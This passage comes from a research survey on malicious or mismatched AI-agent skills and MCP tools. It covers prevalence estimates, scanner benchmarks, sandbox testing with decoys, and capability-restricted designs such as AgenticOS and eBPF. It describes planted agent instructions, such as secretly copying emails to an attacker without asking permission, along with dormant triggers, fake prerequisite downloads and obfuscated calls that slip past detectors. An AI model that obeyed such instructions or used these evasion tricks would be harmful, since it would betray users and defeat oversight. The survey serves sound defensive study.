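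The calculator's harmful part was in its code, which is unusual in this collection. The researchers identified 632 problems in the 157 skills, and 84.2% of them were in SKILL.md, the file of written instructions. Only 8.5% were in executable code. An email skill, for instance, instructed the agent to send the attacker blind copies of messages without mentioning it in conversation, and added "do NOT ask user permission". The postmark-mcp package did much the same with a line of code. The division between instructions and code is less sharp than it looks, because the most common problem, with 159 instances, was downloading and running outside code. In those cases a program may do the damage, but the package doesn't contain it, so a code scanner checking the package can't examine it.

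One publisher also has a large effect on these figures. It produced 85 of the 157 confirmed skills by filling in a template with different brand names, and those skills contained 370 of the 632 problems. Even if all 370 were in written instructions, at least 162 of the other 262 (62%) were too, so the finding holds for other publishers, though perhaps less strongly. The 0.16% depends more on this publisher and would be about 0.07% without it.

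None of the 157 confirmed skills scanned the network for other machines, although scanning is one of the study's 14 patterns and part of the standard AgenticOS example of intent drift. The researchers suggest that attackers have little reason to scan, because a skill already runs with the user's access. The other two parts of that example were common, with 107 skills targeting credentials and 90 sending data out. The sample has too few independent publishers to show that scanning never happens, but reviewers would do better to look first for credential theft and undisclosed connections.

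### Why 157 is a lower bound

The first gap is in the initial scan, which cleared 94,093 skills because they matched no suspicious pattern. The researchers ran almost none of these skills. They checked 150 by hand for a test set, but replaced the 12 doubtful cases that reviewers disagreed about, so the resulting set can't be used to estimate how often the scan misses something.

The study's reported precision of 99.6%, measured on the same test set, is not very informative. A high score was almost guaranteed because the harmless half of the set came from skills that the scan had already cleared, and the malicious half came from the 157 that the full process had already confirmed. The registries' removal of all 157 skills after the researchers reported them is better evidence, though a registry may remove a skill on a credible report without investigating it thoroughly.

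The second gap is the 60-second limit. As with Pérez-Acle's fixed horizon, any program that waits long enough before misbehaving will pass. One confirmed skill, Stealth Ops, downloads another program only when it is running with administrator access, on a company's live server and outside office hours. A short run in a sandbox would normally meet none of these conditions.

To estimate how many attacks they had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed. They judged 1.9% to be attacks, mostly ones that unfold over several sessions, and 4.9% to be legitimate security tools. The other 93.2% contained dormant triggers, meaning code that acts only at a certain time, on a certain kind of machine or after an earlier session.

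The estimate depends heavily on how one counts the dormant triggers:

| What counts as malicious | Estimated number of skills | Share of 98,380 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed skills only | 157 | 0.16% |
| Confirmed skills and missed attacks | 235 | 0.24% |
| Both of these and every skill with a dormant trigger | 4,084 | 4.2% |

A trigger is not malicious in itself. A backup tool may wait until midnight, and a deployment script may run only on a live server. To tell such a tool from Stealth Ops, a reviewer has to know what the trigger sets off and whether the description mentions it. An appendix to the study calls the skills with triggers "dormant malware", which would support the last row, but the study reports neither of these details for the 93.2%.

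Two other results from the study count against the "malware" label. First, 605 of the unconfirmed skills raised warning signs, and most of those were harmless tools. A random tenth of the unconfirmed skills should include about 60 of the 605, and therefore more than 30 harmless tools, but the reviewers counted only 20 legitimate tools in the whole sample of 413. Chance could explain part of the difference, but the reviewers may also have put harmless tools in the "dormant" group. Second, if every skill with a trigger were malware, the initial scan would have been right about 95% of the skills it flagged, yet the researchers built the sandbox because they believed such a scan could not reliably separate malicious skills from harmless ones.

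The second row is therefore the most defensible estimate, although it rests on about eight missed attacks in the sample and leaves out whatever the initial scan missed. A full count would also include an unknown share of the dormant skills.

### Why 10% and 0.16% do not conflict

The two headline figures differ by a factor of about 60, but they measure different things. Shi and colleagues counted any substantial disagreement between description and code, whatever its cause. The skills study counted only deliberate harm for which reviewers had evidence from a run.

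The sales agent that never draws its promised chart and the weather tool that looks up exchange rates would both count towards the 10% but not the 0.16%. About three quarters of the mismatches in MCP tools concern functionality, so most of the 10% are cases that a malware search would not target. The remaining quarter includes undisclosed log and temporary files as well as data leaks, many of which are probably oversights.

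The studies also treat uncertain cases in opposite ways. DCIChecker compared the code of every tool that had a description with that description and gave a verdict on each. The skills study counted a skill as harmless, without comparing it with its description, if it didn't match a suspicious pattern. It also counted a suspicious skill as harmless if it did nothing alarming within 60 seconds. DCIChecker's approach can catch a mismatch in code that never runs during a test, while the skills study's approach is designed to avoid false accusations.

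Finally, one study covers individual tools on Python MCP servers, while the other covers whole skills, which include instructions as well as code. Their figures would not be directly comparable even if the definitions were the same. Dividing 0.16% by 10% does not give the share of mismatches that are malicious, because some malicious skills have no mismatch and nobody has measured both rates on the same collection with these methods.

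### Other estimates for skills

Studies that count skills with mismatches, not just malicious skills, report rates much higher than 10%. Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry. That figure counts skills by name and excludes mismatches their software could not categorize. When they counted every skill separately and included all mismatches, the share rose to 91.0%.

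A high mismatch rate is not surprising, since a skill can fail on any of the 29 capabilities, and the average skill had five mismatches. The largest category was undisclosed sending of credentials over the network, with 11,870 cases. A skill can fall into this category without stealing anything. If it sends the user's key to log in to an online service and the author never mentions the login, it has a mismatch even though it does exactly what the user wanted.

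*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) reports inconsistencies in 329 of 488 skills from GitHub (67.4%). The share was 59.4% among skills that consist only of documents and about 86% among the 148 that also include working files such as scripts. This difference fits the idea that including code creates more chances for a mismatch with the description. These rates do not measure how often a skill causes harm when it runs.

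*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates what a skill can do from whether it is malicious. The team examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026, and chose which to run without first filtering for suspicious ones. About half showed evidence that they could run commands on the user's computer, but only about one in twenty were judged suspicious or malicious. That second rate is roughly 30 times the confirmed rate in the January study, but each verdict is a score from an automated analysis. The team had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand, so they give no false-alarm rate. They read 140 of the cleared skills in full and found no missed threats, which suggests that at most about 2% of cleared skills are threats.

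They also examined an optional field where a skill's author lists the tools it uses, which is the closest thing most skills have to a manifest. Only 770 skills listed any tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The share was 88% on one marketplace, ClawHub, and 31% on the other, skillsmp. These omissions are weaker evidence of deception than they may seem. The field lists the tools the agent may use without asking the user, but it doesn't prevent the skill from using others. It also can't express access to passwords, so even a careful author could not use it to give a complete account.

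| Study | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Skills confirmed as malicious | 0.16% of 98,380 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Skills that an automated analysis judged suspicious or malicious | About 5% of 6,309 |
| Shi and colleagues | MCP tools whose description and code disagree | 9.93% of 19,200 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Tool lists that leave out something the skill can do | 59% of 770 |
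| *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* | Skills with at least one inconsistency | 67.4% of 488 |
| Wu and colleagues | Skills with at least one mismatch among 29 capabilities | 80.0% of 49,943 |

The 10% to 13% rate for MCP tools is probably the most useful of these figures for a user deciding whether to trust a description, because the researchers compared each description directly with the code and checked a sample of both flagged and unflagged tools. This rate does not cover skills, and no study of skills has yet produced an equally well-checked one.

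The skill figures are also going out of date quickly. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), published in July, covers 1,434,046 skills, more than 14 times as many as the January collection. Nearly all of them have a description, but only 20% give a version number. Without one, a user can't easily tell whether a skill has changed since a researcher examined it.

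## How well detectors find hidden behaviour in controlled tests

A benchmark is a collection of skills that researchers have already labelled harmful or harmless, so they can count how many harmful ones a detector misses. In a scan of a live registry, they can only estimate that number. Benchmark labels usually record harm, not whether a skill matches its description, so these tests mostly cover undeclared effects. For example, a skill that never draws its promised chart would count as harmless.

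The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless skills that a scanner flags. Researchers often combine precision ($P$, the share of flags that are right) and recall ($R$, the share of harmful skills caught) into one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only when both are high.

### Rules, model review and decoys

The scanners that need the least computation apply fixed rules to a package without running it. A rule might match a command that downloads a script and runs it. Data-flow analysis traces values through the code, for instance from a line that reads a password file to a line that sends data over the network. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based scanner that looks for skills that both access secrets and use the network. Many legitimate skills do both, because logging in to an online service requires both.

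A language model can instead read the whole package and judge whether each sensitive operation fits the advertised task. Some scanners combine this review with rules. In Cisco's Skill Scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove what the rules found. In NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a second model pass keeps only the findings it confirms. But Yang and colleagues found cases where a reviewing model identified a malicious instruction, then rated it too mild to block or dismissed it in a later review.

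The third method is to run the component in a sandbox stocked with decoys, such as fake passwords and private files, and record what happens to them. The method predates AI agents. Pandey and colleagues cite Hulk, a 2014 system that ran 48,332 browser extensions on web pages that adapted to each extension, and SkillExplorer, which ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020.

### How SkillSentry tests a skill

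*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses all three methods, but only a completed run can produce a verdict of "unsafe". Suppose the uploading sales agent is now a skill that sends the table away only if it finds a key for a cloud storage account on the user's computer.

SkillSentry first works out a *capability contract*, the set of files, operations and outputs that the advertised task needs. The sales skill's contract covers reading one table and writing one report. Requesting extra permissions does not widen a skill's contract. The contract also reflects the deployer's policy, so SkillSentry's sense of intent drift falls somewhere between those of AgenticOS and Microsoft.

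Next, SkillSentry searches the instructions, scripts and dependencies for anything that might exceed the contract, and writes a test plan for each suspicious behaviour. The plan for the sales skill would name the trigger (a cloud key), the expected action (an upload), the reason the upload exceeds the contract, and the evidence that would show it had happened. A language model checks each plan against the package's contents and discards any that they do not support.

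SkillSentry then builds two environments. The ordinary one contains only what the task needs, in this case the table. The decoy one, which Li and colleagues call a *honey world*, is identical except for one extra item, a fake cloud key with a unique marking. An agent does the same job in each environment, once with the skill and once without it:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
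| Ordinary environment | Writes the report | Writes the report |
| Decoy environment | Writes the report | Writes the report and uploads the table |

The runs without the skill matter because an agent may do odd things on its own. If the agent had opened the fake key in both decoy runs, SkillSentry would not attribute that to the skill. If a run reveals a further condition, such as a missing settings file, SkillSentry can add that item and try again.

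Finally, a second model review checks what remains. An effect counts only if it happened with the skill and not without it, it was completed, the package's content explains it, and the task does not need it. The agent's own account of what it did doesn't count, and touching a decoy is not a violation in itself.

One of the real test cases is the skill oura-briefing. Its documentation says the skill deletes temporary files only after the user confirms. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming the deletion. The files disappeared when the skill was on but not when it was off, and a repeat run gave the same result. Skill Vetter, a set of instructions that guides an AI agent through reviewing a package, had accepted the documentation's claim and passed the skill.

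SkillSentry can give three verdicts. "Unsafe" means that it confirmed at least one violation. "No verified violation" means that every required test finished and none produced a violation. "Unresolved" means that it could not trigger the behaviour it needed to test, perhaps because the code waits for a condition that the test environment can't supply. A scanner with only two verdicts would have to label such a skill safe, or unsafe without proof. The program that uploads the table if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture should be judged unresolved, since no practical run would reach the upload.

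### Results on two benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven configurations of three other scanners on two benchmarks, SkillTrustBench and MalSkillBench. SkillTrustBench, which Tencent researchers introduced in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), has 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 marketplace skills. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) lists 2,863 of the cases as malicious, 1,014 as suspicious and 1,643 as normal. MalSkillBench has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Skill Vetter appears twice below because Li and colleagues ran it under two agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw.

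| Scanner | SkillTrustBench recall | False alarms | F1 | MalSkillBench recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, rules only | 82.13% | 28.36% | 84.60% | 47.21% | 20.70% | 56.14% |
| SkillSpector with a model | 91.15% | 45.22% | 86.68% | 53.25% | 20.88% | 61.06% |
| Cisco, rules only | 79.13% | 30.49% | 82.41% | 44.68% | 13.08% | 56.57% |
| Cisco, rules and data flow | 81.15% | 37.13% | 82.43% | 51.75% | 18.20% | 60.81% |
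| Cisco with a model | 97.03% | 53.68% | 88.30% | 96.15% | 38.78% | 81.66% |
| Skill Vetter (Hermes) | 96.96% | 42.85% | 90.14% | 97.62% | 9.15% | 94.36% |
| Skill Vetter (OpenClaw) | 97.52% | 49.48% | 89.27% | 98.73% | 3.88% | **97.44%** |
| SkillSentry | 96.12% | 4.15% | **96.08%** | 94.74% | 2.33% | 96.43% |

On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms. Three other configurations caught slightly more harmful skills, but each flagged more than 40% of the harmless ones. On MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter under OpenClaw had a higher F1 than SkillSentry because it caught more harmful skills and raised only slightly more false alarms. When researchers rewrote harmful skills without changing what they do, most scanners' scores fell sharply, while SkillSentry's average fell only slightly.

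The SkillSentry row may not be comparable with the others. Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate together determine the mix of skills behind a result:

$$\frac{\text{harmless}}{\text{harmful}} = \frac{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{precision})}{\text{precision} \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

On MalSkillBench, the published figures for each of the other seven configurations imply a ratio of harmless to harmful skills of about 1.01, which matches the benchmark's 4,000 harmless and 3,944 harmful skills. SkillSentry's figures, which include a precision of 98.18%, imply a ratio of 0.75. They fit a set of only 100 skills in which SkillSentry caught 54 of 57 harmful skills and flagged 1 of 43 harmless ones, though any multiple of these counts would also fit. On SkillTrustBench, the ratio is 0.42 for the other scanners and 0.96 for SkillSentry.

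Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they describe only their cost measurements as sampled. They may have run SkillSentry on fewer skills, or left out those with an unresolved verdict. Leaving those out would inflate its recall, and they don't report how many there were. If the MalSkillBench result does come from 100 skills, one more detection would have raised SkillSentry's F1 to 97.3%, so Skill Vetter's narrow lead means little.

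On a sample from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took 119 seconds per skill, compared with 22 for Skill Vetter under OpenClaw, and sent about 60 times as much text to a language model.

### How much comes from running the skill

Running skills without first reading their code detected almost none of the harmful ones. When Li and colleagues removed the source analysis, recall fell to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench, though there were no false alarms. With source analysis alone, recall was 80% and 84%. These percentages fit samples of 25 harmful and 25 harmless skills, so the 8% is probably two skills. The drop is still too large to be chance. It occurs because an ordinary task rarely creates the condition that triggers a hidden behaviour.

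Without decoys, recall was again 80% and 84%. Without the final check that an effect was completed and came from the skill, the average false-alarm rate rose from about 3% to 34%. Most of the hidden behaviour is therefore found by reading the source, and running the skill mostly reduces false alarms.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, got more out of execution. They gave the same model-based reviewer different kinds of evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

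| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and rule-based findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox record | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The agent in the sandbox, which used Claude Opus 4.8, skipped dangerous steps and wrote down what it had refused to do and why, so the sandbox record includes the agent's judgements as well as what happened when it ran the skill. The main reviewer used a different model, Qwen3.5 122B. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a second model read the skill, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of running it.

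### How researchers built MalSkillBench

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) built *MalSkillBench* to cover more than the attacks already in circulation. They defined 108 combinations of attack route, harmful behaviour and hiding place, and had a language model write skills for each one, using popular harmless skills as cover. A coding agent then ran every candidate in a sandbox that recorded file, process and network activity. If the expected behaviour did not appear, the model received feedback and could try up to three more times. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two researchers checked 300 of these by hand and agreed with every label.

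Guo and colleagues call the benchmark "runtime-verified", a term that fits attacks in code better than attacks in written instructions. Attacks in code leave traces, such as a connection to a named server. For attacks through instructions alone, a model judged the agent's reply, and a skill also passed verification if the agent recognised the attack and refused. In those cases, the run shows that the skill contains an attack but doesn't show that the attack works.

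Guo and colleagues collected the remaining malicious skills from public registries (703) and the test suites of existing scanners (27). The 4,000 harmless skills are the most downloaded on the registry ClawHub.

Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on the whole collection. The full version of a scanner from the software company Sentry had the highest F1, 88.6%. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 937 harmless ones. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 86.6% with 620 false alarms. VirusTotal raised only four false alarms but caught 21.6%. Guo and colleagues did not test Skill Vetter, which later did much better than any of these in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

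Two accounts published 81% of the 703 real skills, so the sample of attacks is narrower than its size suggests. 86.3% of the skills contain instructions for the user or agent to install a fake "prerequisite", which is the actual malware. After removing duplicates, Yang and colleagues had 193 skills and confirmed 148 of them as malicious.

Such a narrow sample can badly distort a comparison. VirusTotal's recall was 87.9% on the 703 real skills because most of them deliver known malware, which it recognises. It caught only 9.1% of the skills in that set that steal credentials by other means. In a third test, *AgentTrap* (2026), VirusTotal flagged none of 91 malicious skills, while a language model reading the files flagged 80.

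### Screening a whole registry quickly

At 119 seconds per skill, SkillSentry would take 138 days to test 100,000 skills one after another. Two other designs are faster but collect less evidence.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, trained a small language model to score how likely each skill is to be malicious. The model reads only SKILL.md, so it can't detect behaviour that exists only in bundled code. It scores each skill in a single pass and can process 100,000 skills in under eight hours. Because the score is continuous, an operator can choose how many false alarms to accept. At the default setting, SkillScreen caught 95.6% of malicious skills from attack families absent from its training data, with 3.3% false alarms. Raising recall to 99% increased false alarms to 22.6%. General-purpose models asked for a probability gave so few distinct values that reaching 99% recall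 meant flagging at least 87% of harmless skills.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) presents Locate-and-Judge, which uses a small model to choose which passages to examine closely. As a language model processes text, numbers called attention weights determine how much it draws on each word. An agent will probably follow a planted instruction only if the instruction attracts attention, so Locate-and-Judge ranks passages by the attention they receive and sends the top five to a larger model to judge. In a laboratory test, it caught 11 of 21 malicious skills with no false alarms.

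Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for about $34. They reviewed 359 flagged skills and judged 131 malicious, 80 to be security tools that could be used for good or harm, and 27 harmless. The reviewers could not agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83% excludes both the security tools and the disputed cases. Precision would be 36% if all 359 were included and only the 131 counted as correct.

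With Locate-and-Judge, which gave it less text to read, the larger model flagged 109 of the 131 malicious skills. It flagged only 81 when it read every skill in full, perhaps because long stretches of ordinary documentation obscured the harmful passage. Neither count gives the true recall, because nobody reviewed the skills that both methods cleared.

### False alarms among 100,000 skills

In these benchmarks, harmful skills make up about half the collection or more. In a registry they are rare, which changes what an alarm means even if the scanner works exactly as well. Take 100,000 skills and assume that 160 are malicious, in line with the 0.16% that researchers confirmed in the January 2026 collection. With SkillSentry's rates from SkillTrustBench:

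$$\text{malicious skills caught} = 160 \times 0.9612 \approx 154$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 99{,}840 \times 0.0415 \approx 4{,}143$$

Only 154 of the 4,297 alarms, or 3.6%, point to a malicious skill. Reviewing all the alarms at ten minutes each would take about 700 hours. The table shows the same calculation for other scanners.

| Scanner and source of its rates | Caught (of 160) | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
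|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry, SkillTrustBench | 154 | 4,143 | 3.6% |
| Cisco with a model, SkillTrustBench | 155 | About 53,600 | 0.3% |
| SkillScreen, unseen attack families | 153 | About 3,300 | 4.4% |
| VirusTotal, MalSkillBench | 35 | About 100 | 26% |

SkillSentry's false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of 27, to about 0.15%, for half of its alarms to be correct. Measuring a rate that low would require testing it on thousands of harmless skills.

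The true number of malicious skills may be even lower. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills behind the 0.16% figure and confirmed only 95 as intentionally malicious. That would leave about 97 malicious skills in 100,000, while the number of false alarms would barely change.

A larger share of alarms would be correct if the target were any mismatch between description and behaviour, since mismatches are far more common than malice. If 10% of skills had one, roughly the rate found in MCP tools, 72% of alarms would be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate. But SkillSentry has not been shown to achieve that recall on ordinary mismatches, and it ignores missing functions by design.

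### Why benchmark rates may not carry over

Skill Vetter under OpenClaw flagged 49.48% of the harmless skills in SkillTrustBench but 3.88% of those in MalSkillBench. In the registry of 100,000 skills, the first rate would give about 49,400 false alarms and the second about 3,900. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless skills are tested. Those in MalSkillBench are popular and had already passed ClawHub's security screening, which probably removed some of the skills most likely to set off a scanner.

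Scanners trained on examples are especially likely to misjudge unfamiliar harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines 13 public collections, reports that scanners score well on skills from the sources they were trained on but much worse on skills from other sources. In tests by Huang and colleagues, SkillScreen's false-alarm rate at its default setting rose from 3.3% to 36.0% on sources it had not been trained on. One of those sources contained pairs of skills built from the same template, one with a harmless command and the other with a destructive command. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless versions as well as the 90 harmful ones, apparently because it was reacting to the template rather than the command.

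A detector's score can depend as much on its underlying language model as on the skills it is tested on. Yang and colleagues tested AI-Infra-Guard on a set of real malicious and harmless skills and measured an F1 of 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another. With its best models, the scanner exceeds 0.98 on SkillTrustBench, which comes from the scanner's own developer. SkillSentry's F1 on SkillTrustBench ranged from 0.8182 to 0.9608 depending on the model. Li and colleagues attribute most of this variation to how each model interprets what the advertised task allows.

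Results from live registries are consistent with these doubts. Yang and colleagues report that SkillSpector recommends against installing 45.8% of about 85,000 skills on ClawHub, more than twice its false-alarm rate on MalSkillBench. If any of the estimates above is roughly right, few of those skills are malicious.

Different scanners also flag different skills. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a rule-based scanner on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills flagged at all, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged just 0.69% of the collection. In *Context Matters* (2026), all five scanners flagged 33 of 27,111 skills. Some disagreement is reasonable, since VirusTotal looks for known malware and SkillSpector for risky instructions and permissions. But if a registry waited for scanners to agree in order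 to cut false alarms, it would also miss most of the harmful skills that only one scanner can recognise.

### Proof from a run

A scanner that reads the oura-briefing script can report that it contains a delete command. SkillSentry's runs show that files disappeared without confirmation, and that they stayed in place when the skill was off. Anyone can repeat the run to check. A finite run like this can confirm a violation more directly than reading the script can. However, the result applies only to the test environment, which a language model simulates, including the services that a skill contacts. A real service might respond differently.

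A run in which nothing malicious happens proves much less than one that exposes malicious behaviour. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a skill can't be called harmless just because it showed no malicious behaviour in a sandbox. SkillSentry's "no verified violation" result is stronger because it means every planned test reached the behaviour it targeted. It still covers only the behaviours the source analysis picked out, under the conditions the tests created. The halting problem shows that no finite set of runs can establish in general that a program will never misbehave.

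A test also cannot cover instructions or code that arrive after it, as happened with the Paperclip skills. This is one reason to keep monitoring an agent after deployment.

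## Restricting what an agent's code can do

A test can catch the sales agent's upload only if the upload happens during the test. Another approach is to limit the operations available to the agent. The operator then considers what the agent could do with those operations instead of predicting what it will do.

Suppose the sales agent has only two operations, reading the sales table and writing the summary report. No sequence of these operations sends anything over a network, so any attempt to upload the table will fail. The operator can confirm this without reading the agent's code. It holds even if the code searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, or if a language model writes the code after the review.

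In symbols, let $G$ be the set of operations an agent receives, and let $\text{reach}(G)$ be every effect that some sequence of those operations can produce. If a program $p$ has no other way to act, then

$$\text{effects}(p) \subseteq \text{reach}(G)$$

If the manifest declares everything in $\text{reach}(G)$, no program limited to $G$ can have an undeclared effect. The operator needs to check this only once for each list of operations, however many programs use it. But if $\text{reach}(G)$ includes an upload, the operator learns only that the agent could upload something, not that it will.

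The question is also easy to answer only if the operations are narrow. If one of them can run any program on the computer, $\text{reach}(G)$ includes almost everything the computer can do.

### Interfaces generated from the manifest

Zhao and colleagues designed AgenticOS to keep the operations narrow. They have not implemented it and report no measurements, so its security and overhead are untested.

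An ordinary Linux program interacts with anything outside itself through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The call `open` opens a file, `socket` creates a network connection point, and `execve` runs another program. These calls are deliberately general, so a program that can call `socket` can try to reach any address over any protocol, and one that can call `execve` can use every program installed on the machine. AgenticOS permanently withholds these three calls and nine others from agents.

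AgenticOS instead offers 28 narrower operations, such as `ReadDeclaredDoc`, `FetchJSON` and `SendMessage`. Before an agent starts, a builder program called Weaver reads the manifest and generates a table containing only the operations declared there. The sales agent's manifest lists no network domains, so its table has no operation for using the network or looking up a domain name. A conventional system would include the network call and use a permission check to block it.

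Each call must also carry a capability, an unforgeable token that permits one kind of action on one resource. A network capability fixes the domain, the beginning of the web path, the method, the type of data and a usage budget. If the sales agent had a capability to fetch exchange rates from one address, it could not use that capability to upload a file there.

The design has four main components:

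| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ghost Kernel | Keeps agents' memory separate, gives each agent processor time, and records a fingerprint of its starting state |
| Logic Shutter | Compares each call with the manifest, issues capabilities and keeps the log |
| Agent Capsule | Runs the agent's own code |
| Semantic Boundary Gateway | Carries out approved actions in the outside world and holds the passwords and keys they require |

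Zhao and colleagues describe four layers of defence against intent drift. High-risk agents must be written in a restricted language. Agents in general-purpose languages go through conservative static analysis, which rejects any call it does not recognise. Agents that pass are monitored as they run, with resource budgets and audits of their output. Finally, a person or a policy must approve actions that affect the outside world.

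### A sales agent with a hidden scanner

Suppose someone submits a sales agent with the usual manifest. Its code contains a hidden routine that scans the office network for other machines, searches for passwords, and sends what it finds to an outside server along with the table.

If the operator classes the agent as high-risk, its author has to write it in a language whose only outside operations are those in the manifest. Zhao and colleagues do not specify such a language, but with their operation names the faithful agent might look like this:

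```
table  = ReadDeclaredDoc("sales_table")
totals = TransformTable(table, "sum by month")
report = RenderDoc(totals)
WriteDeclaredDoc("summary_report", report)
```

The author cannot translate the scanner into this language because the language has no instruction for contacting another machine. It could still include loops and arithmetic, since an agent that looped forever would only use up its time budget.

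The protection depends on the operator classing the agent as high-risk, and the design gives no test for that. A malicious author would describe the agent as routine and write it in Python. It would then go to the second layer, where Weaver searches the code for calls that the manifest does not cover. A plain call to a network function fails immediately. The author might instead assemble the function's name while the program runs:

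```
name = "con" + "nect"
call(network, name, address)
```

An analyser may not be able to determine which function the second line calls. A scanner that looks for known dangerous calls could miss it, but Weaver must reject any call it cannot identify, so it rejects this version too. It also rejects an honest author's code that uses the same technique to choose between a bar chart and a line chart.

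Before admitting the agent, Weaver must also check that the library supplying the operations has valid signatures, and that data can flow from inputs to outputs only along paths the organisation allows. The build must be reproducible, so that an outside auditor can get an identical result from the same manifest and code.

If a flaw in the analysis lets the scanner through, the hidden routine starts running but finds no network operation in its table. Its search for passwords also fails, because the Gateway keeps them out of the agent's reach. The third layer can stop the agent if it exhausts its budget or produces unusual output. If the manifest had included permission to email the report, the fourth layer would let a person refuse to send it.

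The hidden routine can still leak data through the report. If the table names individual clients and the whole company receives the report, the routine can print the names in a footnote or encode them in the order of the rows. This harms the clients only if someone who shouldn't know the names reads the report, so the attacker needs access to it or an accomplice who has it. The agent can also write false totals or leave out a promised chart. A fixed template with space for twelve monthly figures would remove the footnote, but the figures could still be false.

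### What the Linux eBPF verifier accepts and rejects

The best evidence on how such restrictions work in practice comes from eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into the kernel. These programs can, for example, filter network traffic or measure performance. A faulty program in the kernel could expose or crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks each one before it runs.

The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes a restriction much like the AgenticOS manifest. Each type of program may call only certain functions, so a program that filters network traffic has a different set from one that traces system activity. The verifier also follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the values that each register, a small storage slot in the processor, could hold. For example, it rejects a program that reads a register before writing to it.

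The verifier rejects unbounded loops and very long programs so that this analysis will finish. *SafeBPF* (2024) gives the length limit as 4,096 instructions for ordinary users and one million for privileged ones.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program has an 800-byte storage area and writes two records into it, one after the other. The first record takes up $u$ bytes, where $u$ is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte $u$ and may use the remaining $800 - u$ bytes, so it ends no later than

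$$u + (800 - u) = 800$$

The verifier tracks the starting point and the length separately. It knows that each is between 0 and 800, but not that one shrinks as the other grows. Adding the two ranges gives

$$[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]$$

The verifier rejects the program because 1,600 is beyond the end of the storage area. The rejection results from a shortcut that keeps the analysis fast, not from undecidability.

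Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from sources such as programming forums, bug reports and the kernel's tests. The program had a bug in 191 cases, but the developer's code was correct in the other 44 (19%). In 18 of those 44, the compiler had turned the code into a form the verifier could not follow. In 14, the system was set up incorrectly, and in 12, the verifier was too limited. People post about rejections that puzzle them, so 19% is probably not the rate in everyday work.

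Developers often can't tell from the error message what kind of rejection they have. Nearly half of the 235 rejections returned the same generic error code, and one message covered nine different causes. AI models also struggled to repair rejected programs from the verifier's log. One model fixed 22 of 75 programs with the raw log, and 38 when Zheng and colleagues' tool showed where the verifier had lost the proof it needed. An operator who adopts AgenticOS's rule of rejecting unrecognised calls would need to provide similar explanations, or honest authors would waste time guessing what to change.

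### Errors in the verifier and in the operations

The restriction $\text{effects}(p) \subseteq \text{reach}(G)$ holds only if the software that enforces it works. A small mistake can break it, as in CVE-2022-23222, a verifier bug from 2022. Some kernel functions return either a memory address or zero, and a program has to check which it received before using the result. For one recently added type of address, the verifier let programs do arithmetic on the returned value before this check. An attacker could copy the value and add 1 to the copy. If the original was zero, the verifier recorded the copy as zero too, although it was really 1. Attackers could use this discrepancy to read and write memory that the program should never have reached.

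*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025. It attributes 520 to the verifier and 1,851, about two thirds, to the runtime, which includes the functions that programs call and the kernel objects those functions handle. Kernel bug fixes supplied 88% of the cases and public vulnerability records only 7%, so many may be ordinary faults that nobody could have exploited. But if AgenticOS followed the same pattern, most of its faults would be in the code that carries out operations such as `ReadDeclaredDoc`, which runs after Weaver's checks.

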